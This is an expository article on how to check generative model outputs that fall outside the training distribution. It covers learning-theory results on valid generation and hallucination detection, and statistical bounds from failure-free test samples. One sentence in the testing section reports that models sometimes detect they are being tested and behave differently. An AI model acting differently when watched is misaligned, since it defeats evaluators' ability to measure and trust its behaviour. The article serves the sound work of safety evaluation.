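# Validating generative model outputs outside the training distribution

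## What it means to validate outputs beyond the training data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, pictures, code or designs for molecules. Validating an output means checking whether it meets a stated requirement, such as that a claim is true or that a picture shows what the user asked for. Checking is fairly simple when outputs resemble things people have already examined. But people mostly want generative models for things that do not exist yet, so much of what the models produce matches nothing in their training data or in the tests developers ran before release.

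### Training, sampling and testing

Developers build these systems in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration with other software, release, and monitoring after release. During pre-training, the model processes up to trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, learns to remove random noise from pictures until it can produce a picture from pure noise. Post-training then refines the model with more specific examples and rewards for desirable outputs.

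At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random. The settings for that draw affect how much of the output is new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the training data of Pythia-12B, an open language model, for every ten-token sequence in text the model had generated. Under ordinary sampling, 93% of the sequences were absent from the training data. At a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours the likeliest tokens, the figure fell to 71%. The generator being tested is therefore the model together with its sampling settings, and a test result for one setting may not hold for another.

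Before release, developers run the generator on a set of prompts and grade the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test prompts as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real user prompts that testers picked because they were difficult or adversarial. Such prompts are good for stress-testing but are a poor guide to how often failures will occur in ordinary use, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This is one source of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release don't reliably predict performance afterwards.

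Validating outputs beyond the training data involves three probability distributions. The training distribution, *p*, is the one the training examples came from. The output distribution, *q*, describes what the generator produces for a given prompt. The deployment distribution, *D*, describes the prompts and contexts the generator receives after release. The failure rate that users experience is the probability that an output drawn from *q* is invalid when its prompt is drawn from *D*. Developers have samples from *p* and can draw as many from *q* as their budget allows. Before release, they have no samples from *D*, only stand-ins such as users' conversations with an earlier model.

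Training pulls *q* towards *p*, but the two do not coincide. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gap with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that picks each word by looking only at the two before it. A trigram model of *Wall Street Journal* text produced a sentence containing the phrase "rates of interest stores as Mexico". Each short run of words is plausible, but the whole is nonsense. Many valid outputs, such as a correct proof of a new theorem, also have no place in the training distribution. In the paper's formal model, an output can be valid even if *p* gives it zero probability. Being invalid and lying outside the support of the training distribution (the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability) are therefore different properties that need separate checks.

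### Three senses of "outside the training data"

An output can be new by interpolation, extrapolation or recombination. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates these using small diffusion models trained from scratch on synthetic drawings, with exact control over which values appeared in training. In one experiment, the training circles had 16 different radii, the whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. A request for a radius of 12.5 pixels is interpolation because it falls between radii in the training data, while a request for 25 pixels is extrapolation because it falls outside their range. Recombination involves at least two attributes. If the training data contain red circles, blue circles and blue squares, a red square is a recombination because red shapes and squares both appear in the training data, but never together.

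The models drew 100% of the training radii and 96.8% of the interpolated radii correctly, but only 51.5% of those outside the training range. Every trained copy still succeeded at radius 24 and failed at 27 and above. Enlarging the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not close the gap between interpolation and extrapolation.

In a rotation experiment, Sethi and colleagues trained ten copies of one model on arrows at angles between 45° and 315°, changing only the random seed. Inside that range, the copies did about equally well. Outside it, four stayed accurate at every angle, with average errors below 2°, while three were off by more than 30°. Tests within the training range could not have told these copies apart, so evidence about extrapolation has to come from the particular trained model, not from the method used to train it.

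Models can also fail at interpolation. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) uses similar splits to test models that analyse pictures rather than generate them, and reports large drops in accuracy for interpolation, extrapolation and new compositions.

All of this assumes that someone has described the outputs by attributes such as radius or colour. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is not useful when applied directly to pixels. Under the standard geometric definition, a new point is interpolation if it falls within the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region containing all of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this almost never happens above roughly 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly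 through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point falls inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For *d* = 100 that formula gives about 11 trillion points, and even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 dimensions. By this definition nearly every new photograph is extrapolation, including the many that image models handle well.

Which of the three senses applies depends on how people choose to describe the output. A picture may be interpolation when the description lists only its colours and sizes, but recombination when the description also includes which objects stand next to each other. Outsiders also do not know what was in the training data of most commercial models. Sethi and colleagues also prompted eight pre-trained image generators for the same basic skills and found that none followed the requested size, but nobody can tell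 from that result alone which sense of "outside" applies.

### Why novelty says little about validity

Almost every long text or large image is new in the weakest sense, that it isn't a copy. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that generated sequences of more than six words were almost always absent from the training data of the models it examined. In the Pythia study by Merrill and colleagues, 99% of generated 100-token sequences were new. In human text written after the training data was collected, 98% of ten-token sequences and 100% of 100-token sequences were new. The passages Pythia copied were often software licences and boilerplate code.

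These counts somewhat overstate novelty because they rely on exact matching. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to make a reprinted sentence count as a different sequence.

Image generators copy their training data much less when they have more of it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained the same small diffusion model on training sets of different sizes and drew 500 pictures from each version. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 pictures were near-copies. With 500 training images, 103 were, and with 2,000 or more, none were. Large systems can still copy. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, their audit identified 36 of 61 candidate training images as reproduced, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false identifications to 5%. Still, copies are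 the exception for a generator with plenty of data, so a program that only detects whether an output is new would flag nearly everything.

Novel wording may or may not make sense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in human and machine-written fiction, and collected 8,618 annotations. The writers judged about 91% of the expressions with the most unusual wording not to be creative, but "creative" meant sensible, fitting and original all at once, so an ordinary, harmless phrase also failed. Whether an expression made sense in context is more relevant to validity. In text from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, more unusual wording was less likely to make sense, while human writing showed no such tendency. Novelty may therefore be a weak warning sign for some generators, but it does not separate good outputs from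 bad ones.

### The validity oracle

Something other than the training data has to determine which outputs are valid. Hanneke and colleagues give the learner access to an oracle, a function that takes any output and returns 1 if it is invalid and 0 if it is not. In practice, the oracle can be anything that labels outputs, such as a person, a laboratory test, a proof checker or a grading model. Their example is a compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting language used by mathematicians, which rejects a formula with an unmatched brace. An oracle checks only the requirement built into it, so the same compiler will accept an article whose theorems are false.

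Some oracles are more trustworthy than others. For circles, Sethi and colleagues used simple geometry. Their program accepts a picture if the area shared by the drawn shape and the requested circle is at least 90% of their combined area. Judgements about prose are less certain. Saakyan and colleagues' writers had an agreement score of 0.72 on whether an expression fitted its context, where 1 means complete agreement. For large volumes of text, developers now tend to use another model as the grader. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking label conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol's labels of success and failure instead of an older grading model's, on the grounds that the newer model is probably better. That is a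 reasonable choice, but the resulting failure rate is the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol labels outputs as failures, which leaves out any failures it cannot recognise.

### Three claims a certificate can make

A certificate is a statement about outputs that is guaranteed to hold, or holds with a stated confidence, under listed assumptions. Three such statements are easy to confuse.

The single-output claim is that a particular output is valid. A reliable oracle can establish this by checking the output, however unusual it is, without any information about the training data.

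The rate claim is that the failure rate is below a stated number, such as one in 1,000, for a stated distribution of prompts. The claim can be true even if the model fails on some of those prompts, and it does not identify which ones.

The universal claim is that no invalid output can occur. It implies the other two claims and is by far the hardest to support. Hanneke and colleagues note that one can check a generator's invalidity rate by drawing outputs and querying the oracle, but can never be certain that the rate is zero.

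An accurate estimate of a model's failure rate does not guarantee that any particular prompt is safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a safety test of Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model. With five replies per prompt, 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply; with 150 replies per prompt, 290 did. The share of unsafe replies stayed at 0.63% throughout, so five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the rate but not to show that the prompts without a failure were safe. For Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first five replies produced one later.

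### A worked example

Suppose a generator draws pictures with six attributes (shape, colour, size, position, rotation and background), each with ten possible values. There are 1,000,000 possible combinations. A training set of 50,000 images covers at most 5% of them, and a test set of 10,000 images covers at most 1%, so at least 940,000 combinations appear in neither set. Sethi and colleagues' experiment on colour and shape had only 32 combinations, so they could train on up to 75% of them. Covering 75% of the combinations in this example would require at least 750,000 images.

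The 10,000 test images cover at most 1% of the combinations, but if their values are random, they cover practically all pairs of values. Six attributes form 15 pairs of attributes, each with 10 × 10 pairs of values, so there are only 1,500 in total, and every image covers 15 of them. The chance that all 10,000 images miss a given pair, such as red with square, is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero.

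The figure that matters depends on how the generator fails. If it gets every red square wrong, the test will contain about 100 red squares and the fault will be obvious. If it gets only one specific combination of all six values wrong, a test of 10,000 different combinations chosen at random has a 1% chance of including it. Coverage of pairs is reassuring to the extent that failures come from pairs, and we can't learn from the test whether they do.

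If the generator fails only on that one combination and users request all combinations equally often, its failure rate is one in a million. A certificate that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 is then correct, even though the universal claim is false. But the certificate applies only to that distribution of prompts. After release, a fashion might lead 2% of users to request the faulty picture, which would raise the failure rate to 2%, twenty times the certified limit, without any change to the generator.

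We therefore need to ask which of the three claims the evidence on testing and automated checks can support for outputs that nobody has seen before, and what we must assume about the oracle, the prompts and the way failures arise.

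## Theory: learning what counts as valid from examples

Most training data consist of things people thought worth keeping, such as published articles and working code, and few items are labeled as wrong. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from data, helps establish how much such examples reveal about validity and how much is gained by adding an oracle that judges whether an output is valid. Some of its theorems bound a generator's failure rate after a known number of examples and oracle queries. Others address whether a generator never produces anything invalid, and guarantee a correct verdict only eventually, with no known bound on how many examples that takes.

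### Buying validity with oracle queries

Hanneke and colleagues illustrate the problem of learning from valid examples alone with an imagined corpus of poems by four-year-olds and articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model might learn the style of the articles without learning to prove anything, and nothing in the corpus would show that its proofs were false. If false proofs are harmful enough, a model that generates only children's poetry may be better.

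In the formal setting, a learner has a family *Q* of candidate generators and random samples from the training distribution *p*, all of them valid. It can also ask the oracle whether any output is valid. Its final generator must have a failure rate of at most ε₂ and a loss within ε₁ of the best candidate in *Q* that never produces an invalid output. The loss is a penalty that grows as the generator gives real examples less probability. Without the condition on loss, a generator could meet the failure-rate limit by repeating a single training example.

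In their simplest example, an output is a list of *d* numbers, and each candidate generator picks evenly from a box, which sets a range for each number. With two numbers, the box is a rectangle. The smallest rectangle around the training data may contain many invalid points, so the learner looks for a smaller one that avoids them but still covers much of the data. It only needs to consider rectangles with a training example on every side, because any other rectangle can shrink without losing an example. For *n* training examples, that leaves at most *n*^(2*d*) boxes, and the learner can draw outputs from each one and query the oracle. With 100 examples, there are up to 100 million rectangles in two dimensions and up to 10^40 boxes in ten.

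Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case if the learner has to choose a box. To illustrate their construction, suppose there are 600 features that an output can have or lack, and every training example has exactly one of them. A hidden list contains 200 of the features. An output is valid if it has fewer than 100 features, or if all its features are on the hidden list. The learner chooses a box by choosing which features to allow, and the generator then includes each allowed feature with probability one half. To get close to the best possible loss, the learner has to allow at least 200 features. If even one of them is not on the hidden list, more than a quarter of the outputs will be invalid, so the learner must find the exact list.

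The training examples don't help because they show every feature equally often. Queries with fewer than 100 features are always valid and those with more than 200 are always invalid, so only queries in between are informative. But the chance that a random set of 100 features lies entirely on the hidden list is less than one in 10^47, and a failed query rules out few of the possible lists. The published proof shows this using a collection of possible lists, any two of which share fewer than *d*/6 features. An informative query can fit at most one of them, so a failed query eliminates at most one. The collection has e^(*d*/216) lists, which is about 100 for 1,000 features and about 10^20 for 10,000.

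This is recombination at its hardest. The training data show every part on its own and contain no information about which parts go together.

The learner needs far fewer validity checks if it may output a generator from outside *Q*, which is called improper learning. Suppose the real data are always the number 0, and each candidate in *Q* outputs 0 half the time and a number unique to that candidate the other half. If only one of those other numbers is valid, the learner has to search through all of them to find the right candidate. A generator that always outputs 0 is not in *Q*, but it is always valid and fits the data at least as well.

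In each round of the general algorithm, the learner takes the candidate with the lowest loss among those that cannot produce any output already known to be invalid. It draws a batch of outputs from that candidate and queries the oracle. If the whole batch is valid, the learner stops and returns the candidate. Otherwise, it adds the invalid outputs to the known invalid ones and starts another round.

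If the rounds run out, the learner picks one of the earlier candidates at random and adds a filter. An output passes only if some later candidate could also have produced it. Otherwise, the generator replaces it with a fixed valid output. Invalid outputs rarely get through, because the later candidates had to avoid all the invalid outputs found by then. The filter also rarely blocks real examples, because it blocks one only if the learner picked the last candidate that could produce it. With *R* rounds, the chance of that is at most 1 in *R*.

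The number of queries grows in proportion to log|*Q*|/(ε₁²ε₂), where |*Q*| is the number of candidates. Halving the permitted failure rate doubles the queries, and so does squaring the number of candidates. Leaving the family does not always help. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) includes an argument that it brings no essential benefit for sorting items into two classes when the true rule belongs to a reasonably simple known family.

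A deployed model with an output filter and a stock refusal is also improper in this sense, so the exponential bound does not rule out such systems. However, the positive result assumes that the oracle is always right and that at least one candidate in *Q* never fails. Hanneke and colleagues show that a polynomial number of queries is still enough when even the best candidate sometimes fails, but the bound then grows with 1/(ε₁³ε₂³), and they know of no algorithm guaranteed to run in reasonable time.

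### When valid examples are enough

*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that the learner needs no oracle if *Q* contains the true distribution *p*. The learner picks the candidate that gives the training data the highest probability, which is also what developers usually aim for when they train language models.

This succeeds because a candidate with a failure rate above 1% puts more than 1% of its probability on outputs that never occur in the data, which leaves less than 99% for those that do. The chance that it fits *n* random examples as well as *p* is then at most 0.99^*n*, or about 0.00004 for 1,000 examples. With a million such candidates, about 1,700 examples bring the chance that any of them fits the examples as well as *p* below 5%. Rittler and Chaudhuri also show that the dependence on the failure rate can't be improved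 much. With fewer than 1/(8ε₂) examples, any learner that has to choose from *Q* will, on some problem, exceed the permitted failure rate at least a quarter of the time.

Rittler and Chaudhuri argue that today's rich model families can fairly be described as containing *p*, but they leave open what happens when this is false. A bigger limitation for outputs beyond the training distribution is that the method keeps failures rare by keeping the generator close to *p*, so only a small share of its outputs can fall outside the support of *p*. The generator can stay within the permitted failure rate and still fail every time on some rare kind of output, as with the one faulty picture in the earlier worked example. The theorem also assumes that all the training data are valid. If they contain common errors, a generator that matches *p* will reproduce them.

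The required number of examples depends on log|*Q*|, which is about 14 for a million candidates but can be very large when facts do not follow from one another. Suppose a generator has to state the birthdays of a million people. Each of the 365^1,000,000 possible assignments of birthdays is a separate candidate, so log|*Q*| is about 5.9 million. One person's birthday does not help predict another's, so a failure rate below 1% requires training data on about 99% of the people. Kalai and Vempala proved a related lower bound in 2024. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the bound is that a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match actual frequencies) has a hallucination rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data.

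Knowing the general form of the validity rule also reduces the number of oracle queries needed. In Rittler and Chaudhuri's method, the learner fits a generator, gets oracle labels for some of its outputs, fits a validity rule to those labels, and then blocks whatever the rule rejects. This takes roughly *D*/ε₂ queries, where *D* is the VC dimension of the possible rules, meaning the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If the valid region is known to be a box in ten dimensions, for example, *D* is 20. The result requires that well-fitting generators already produce valid outputs reasonably often.

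A learner that knows how its examples were selected can even do without labels. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study the case where data is drawn uniformly at random from all valid outputs and the validity rule belongs to a known class. Their learner needs only valid examples, and the number it needs grows with the VC dimension of the class. Because the sampling is uniform, the learner can draw conclusions from what is missing. If every number from 1 to 1,000 were valid, the chance of drawing 20 even numbers in a row would be about one in a million, so a learner that sees such a run can conclude that odd numbers are probably invalid. Real corpora do not allow this inference, since a correct proof that nobody has written is just as absent as a false one. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, the computation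 can be infeasible even when the learner has enough data and several efficient subroutines.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

An older line of theory, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 and Dana Angluin extended in 1980, makes no assumption about how examples are drawn. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The learner knows a countable collection of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …. An adversary picks a target language *K* from the collection and reveals its strings in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language is *K*. It identifies *K* in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

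Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple collections, such as all the languages that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. Angluin found the exact condition for success, which *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own strings. Any smaller language in the collection that lies wholly inside it must lack at least one of those strings.

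Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the failure with infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, some running upwards from a starting point and some running in both directions. The set of all integers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, say −40, and the progression −40, −39, −38, … contains every member of that finite set but no number below −40. However many examples the learner has seen, it cannot tell whether the number just below the smallest example is valid.

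Producing new valid examples is much easier. If the learner has seen 3 and 7, then 11, 15 and 19 belong to every progression in the collection that contains both. The learner can keep generating correctly even if it never finds out whether −1 is valid. Similarly, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable collection of infinite languages, there is an algorithm that, from some point on, outputs only new strings from *K*.

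As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, a learner that chooses the first language on the list that fits the examples will get stuck if that language contains all of *K* and more, because no valid example can rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead builds a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from a language far along the chain. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), *K* eventually joins the chain, and every language after it lies inside *K*. The algorithm may lose breadth, however, by generating from an ever smaller part of *K*.

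### Detecting hallucinations in the limit

A generator can avoid outputs whose validity is uncertain, but a checker has to judge any output it is given. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gold's model to this task. *K* is now the set of correct statements, and *G* is the set of statements a language model can produce. The detector receives examples from *K* and can check whether any given statement is in *G*. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether *G* contains anything outside *K*. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

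Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that detection from correct examples alone is possible for exactly those collections that a learner can identify in the limit. One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that has identified *K* can go through all possible statements in order and look for one that is in *G* but not in *K*. For the other half, they turn a detector into an identifier by running it on each language on the list as if that language were the model's output. The examples rule out languages that lack some part of *K*, and the detector rules out those that contain statements outside *K*. Eventually, the first language on the list that passes both checks is *K*.

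The arithmetic progressions show what goes wrong when identification is impossible. Suppose *G* is the set of all integers. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must if *K* starts at 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports a hallucination again, then reveals −2, and so on. If the reports eventually stop, *K* has a lowest number and the detector is wrong to treat *G* as valid. If they never stop, the adversary lists every integer, so *G* is valid and the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

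Hallucination detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary must list every possible statement, correct or not, with a true label. The detector can report that *G* does not hallucinate until a statement labelled incorrect turns out to be in *G*, and then report a hallucination.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the task with a collection in which the *i*-th language is the multiples of *i* and the target *K* is the even numbers. A generator of multiples of 4 stays within the target, but a generator of multiples of 3 can produce 9, which is outside it. They mistakenly remark that no detector working from correct examples exists for this collection, though the error does not affect their theorem. The number *i* is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*, because any language in the collection that contains *i* also contains all its multiples. A detector can therefore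 take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, guess that *K* is the multiples of that number, and compare each generator with that guess.

| Correct examples seen | Greatest common divisor | Verdict on multiples of 4 | Verdict on multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 36 | 12 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates (right) |
| 12, 24, 36, 8 | 4 | valid (right) | hallucinates (right) |
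| 12, 24, 36, 8, 2 | 2 | valid (right) | hallucinates (right) |

The verdicts are right from the fourth example on, but the detector cannot determine this from the examples so far. The target might have been all whole numbers, and the next example might have been 5.

If the labelled examples arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, the detector flags the generator of multiples of 3 at the third step, because 3 is labelled "incorrect". It never flags the generator of multiples of 4. A flag is final because it rests on a labelled counterexample. Until a generator is flagged, the detector treats it as valid by default, but that result is always provisional, since the adversary can put off labelling odd multiples of 3 such as 3, 9 and 15 for as long as it likes.

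This detector also only judges outputs that have already been labelled, so the proof doesn't show how a checker could assess something new. Gold's theorem on labelled data, which Li and colleagues also restate, is more useful here. A learner can always guess the first language on the list that is consistent with every label so far. Each wrong language ahead of *K* differs from *K* on some string, and is ruled out when the label for that string arrives. The learner's guess then also classifies unlabelled outputs, although the learner still can't tell when the guess has become correct.

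### How long "in the limit" can take

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector needs. For generation, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough if the collection of possible targets is finite. The same isn't true of identifying the target. For example, if the target is either all strings or all even-length strings, no number of even-length examples is enough to tell which, but a generator can safely produce even-length strings from the start.

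The fixed number of examples can be far too large to be useful. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied it for several kinds of grammar. For context-free grammars, which programmers commonly use to describe the syntax of programming languages, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even with only two candidate grammars. Their proof turns any computer program into a pair of grammars that share exactly 2^*t* strings if the program halts after *t* steps. While the learner has seen only shared strings, it can't tell which grammar is the target, and once it has seen all of them, it has no new output that is valid under both. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient number of examples could therefore decide whether any given program ever halts, which is impossible.

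For simpler languages, we can calculate a bound on the number of examples needed, but it is hardly more useful in practice. For three finite-memory machines with ten states each and a two-letter alphabet, the general guarantee of Arenas and colleagues requires 2^1000 examples. They prove that this double-exponential growth is nearly unavoidable in the worst case.

*No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) gives an example of a collection for which generation succeeds in the limit, but no algorithm can control the errors made within a fixed number of steps. The paper proposes judging algorithms by their performance over a fixed period instead, and notes that Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang have studied a related criterion based on hallucination rates. Both criteria are closer to what a developer needs before a release, when testing has a deadline.

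### What carries over to real checkers

The impossibility theorem of Karbasi and colleagues concerns a very strict form of the universal claim, in which one incorrect statement anywhere in *G* counts as hallucination. Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives practically every string some tiny probability, so *G*, taken literally, contains every false statement and the correct verdict is always "hallucinates". The theorem is informative only if *G* excludes outputs below some probability threshold. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could establish that the density of hallucinations exceeds a set level. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking a single output, or bounding the failure rate of a finished generator, which requires only a sample of its outputs and a reliable oracle.

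Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold when the examples are generated at random, so the negative result does not depend on an adversary choosing them. Random examples help when the learner knows more about how they are drawn. In the work of Kalavasis and colleagues, for example, they are drawn evenly from the whole valid set. Karbasi and colleagues overstate the need for explicit expert feedback when they call it "fundamentally necessary". Labelled errors are necessary only when the collection lacks tell-tales and the checker has no other information about where validity ends.

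Many real checkers do have such information. A compiler, for example, contains the grammar of its programming language and does not need to infer it from working programs. Li and colleagues describe recent work by Peng and others that gives the learner traces of the computation that accepts each string. These traces make identification possible for collections where Gold's result rules it out without them.

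A large collection of valid examples does not, by its size alone, show where validity ends, so a checker that goes beyond those examples needs that information from another source. The algorithms of Hanneke and colleagues and of Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest which outputs to label when labels are limited. Both query the oracle on the fitted generator's own outputs, because those are the outputs whose failure rate matters. If the generator later produces a different kind of output, the old labels may not be much use for checking it.

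In practice, detectors can learn something useful from few labels. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports tests of probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the probes came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples, about 15% of the training set, but another did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the probes had labelled errors to learn from and only had to do well on average on one benchmark. It isn't evidence that 250 labels would be enough for other kinds of questions.

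The positive theorem also assumes that every label is correct. Li and colleagues show that learning can become impossible if even one label may be wrong. In one of their collections, each language contains every string except one. If a single example in the stream may be wrong, no learner can identify the target from supposedly correct examples, because the adversary can list every string, including the one that doesn't belong. If the learner instead sees pairs of strings in which exactly one is correct, it can succeed despite any finite number of errors, even without being told which string is correct, because the missing string appears in every error-free pair.

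In experiments, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy training labels made supervised detectors worse, especially those that adjusted the whole model to the labels. Detectors that used a few labelled examples in the prompt were more robust. When a language model supplied the test labels, errors in those labels gave detectors built on language models higher scores than they got against clean labels.

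## Statistics: what a sample without failures establishes

If an oracle finds no failures in a random sample of a finished generator's outputs, the failure rate may still be above zero, but a simple formula gives the highest rate that is plausible.

### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose the generator fails with probability *p*, and a tester draws *n* independent outputs using prompts from the deployment distribution. All of them are valid with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, so we solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

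Doctors know this formula well. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no cases of a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

If a test of a million outputs finds no failures, the failure rate is at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A billion uses could therefore produce up to 3,000 failures on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, a test of a million outputs has only about a 10% chance of finding a failure, even though a billion uses would produce about 100.

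The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. It isn't the probability that this generator meets the limit, which also depends on what we believed before the test. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then after *n* clean outputs the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice, and that a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions later. For example, suppose one generator has passed all 100 of its tests and another has a well-measured failure rate of 1%. The first may never fail, but its upper limit is 3%, so choosing by upper limits favours the second.

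In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A run without failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

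### Why distance from the training data does not matter

The derivation of the 3/*n* bound doesn't use the training data. Hanneke and colleagues make the same point in their formal model, where the number of oracle queries needed to check a finished generator does not depend on how novel the outputs are. It is proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/δ), where ε is the permitted failure rate and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict.

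A random sample contains novel outputs in roughly the proportion that the generator produces them. If 30% of a generator's outputs are recombinations, a test of 10,000 outputs will contain about 3,000 of them. If all of those are valid, the upper bound on the failure rate for recombinations alone is about 0.1%. Novelty weakens the bound only when the novel outputs are rare. If only one output in 10,000 is of some exotic kind, the test has a 37% chance of containing none, and it gives almost no information about how often that kind fails.

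The bound also depends on the share of failures the oracle recognises. If the oracle recognises half of all failures, a clean sample limits the rate of recognised failures to 3/*n*, so the true rate could be as high as 6/*n*. If the oracle can never recognise a certain kind of failure, no sample is large enough to rule that kind out. Testers can estimate the share an oracle misses by giving it outputs that a more reliable oracle has judged, but only for kinds of failure that are already known.

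The definition of failure can change which of two models looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that a GPT-OSS model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, while a Gemma model produced almost none. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of its replies, substantially more often than GPT-OSS did.

### How many independent tests were there?

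The *n* in the formula counts independent tests, and many test sets contain fewer of these than their size suggests. Developers often write prompts by varying a few templates, so a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. For 520 clean prompts, that would raise the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

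Similarly, extra replies to the same prompt may not lower the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws five replies to each of 2,000 prompts, and all 10,000 are valid. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the extra replies add nothing and the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If failures occur at random regardless of the prompt, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A tester who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth can rely only on the 0.15% limit.

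Failures vary between replies, as in the earlier test of Gemma 3n. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of replies even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model's replies most repeatable.

Researchers don't always state what they counted when they publish results. Kaur discusses a safety test reported in the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic. Testers drew five replies to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, they judged at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with such a reply. But users receive individual replies, and the model card doesn't include enough data to calculate the share of replies in the test that were harmful.

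### Estimating how much is still unseen

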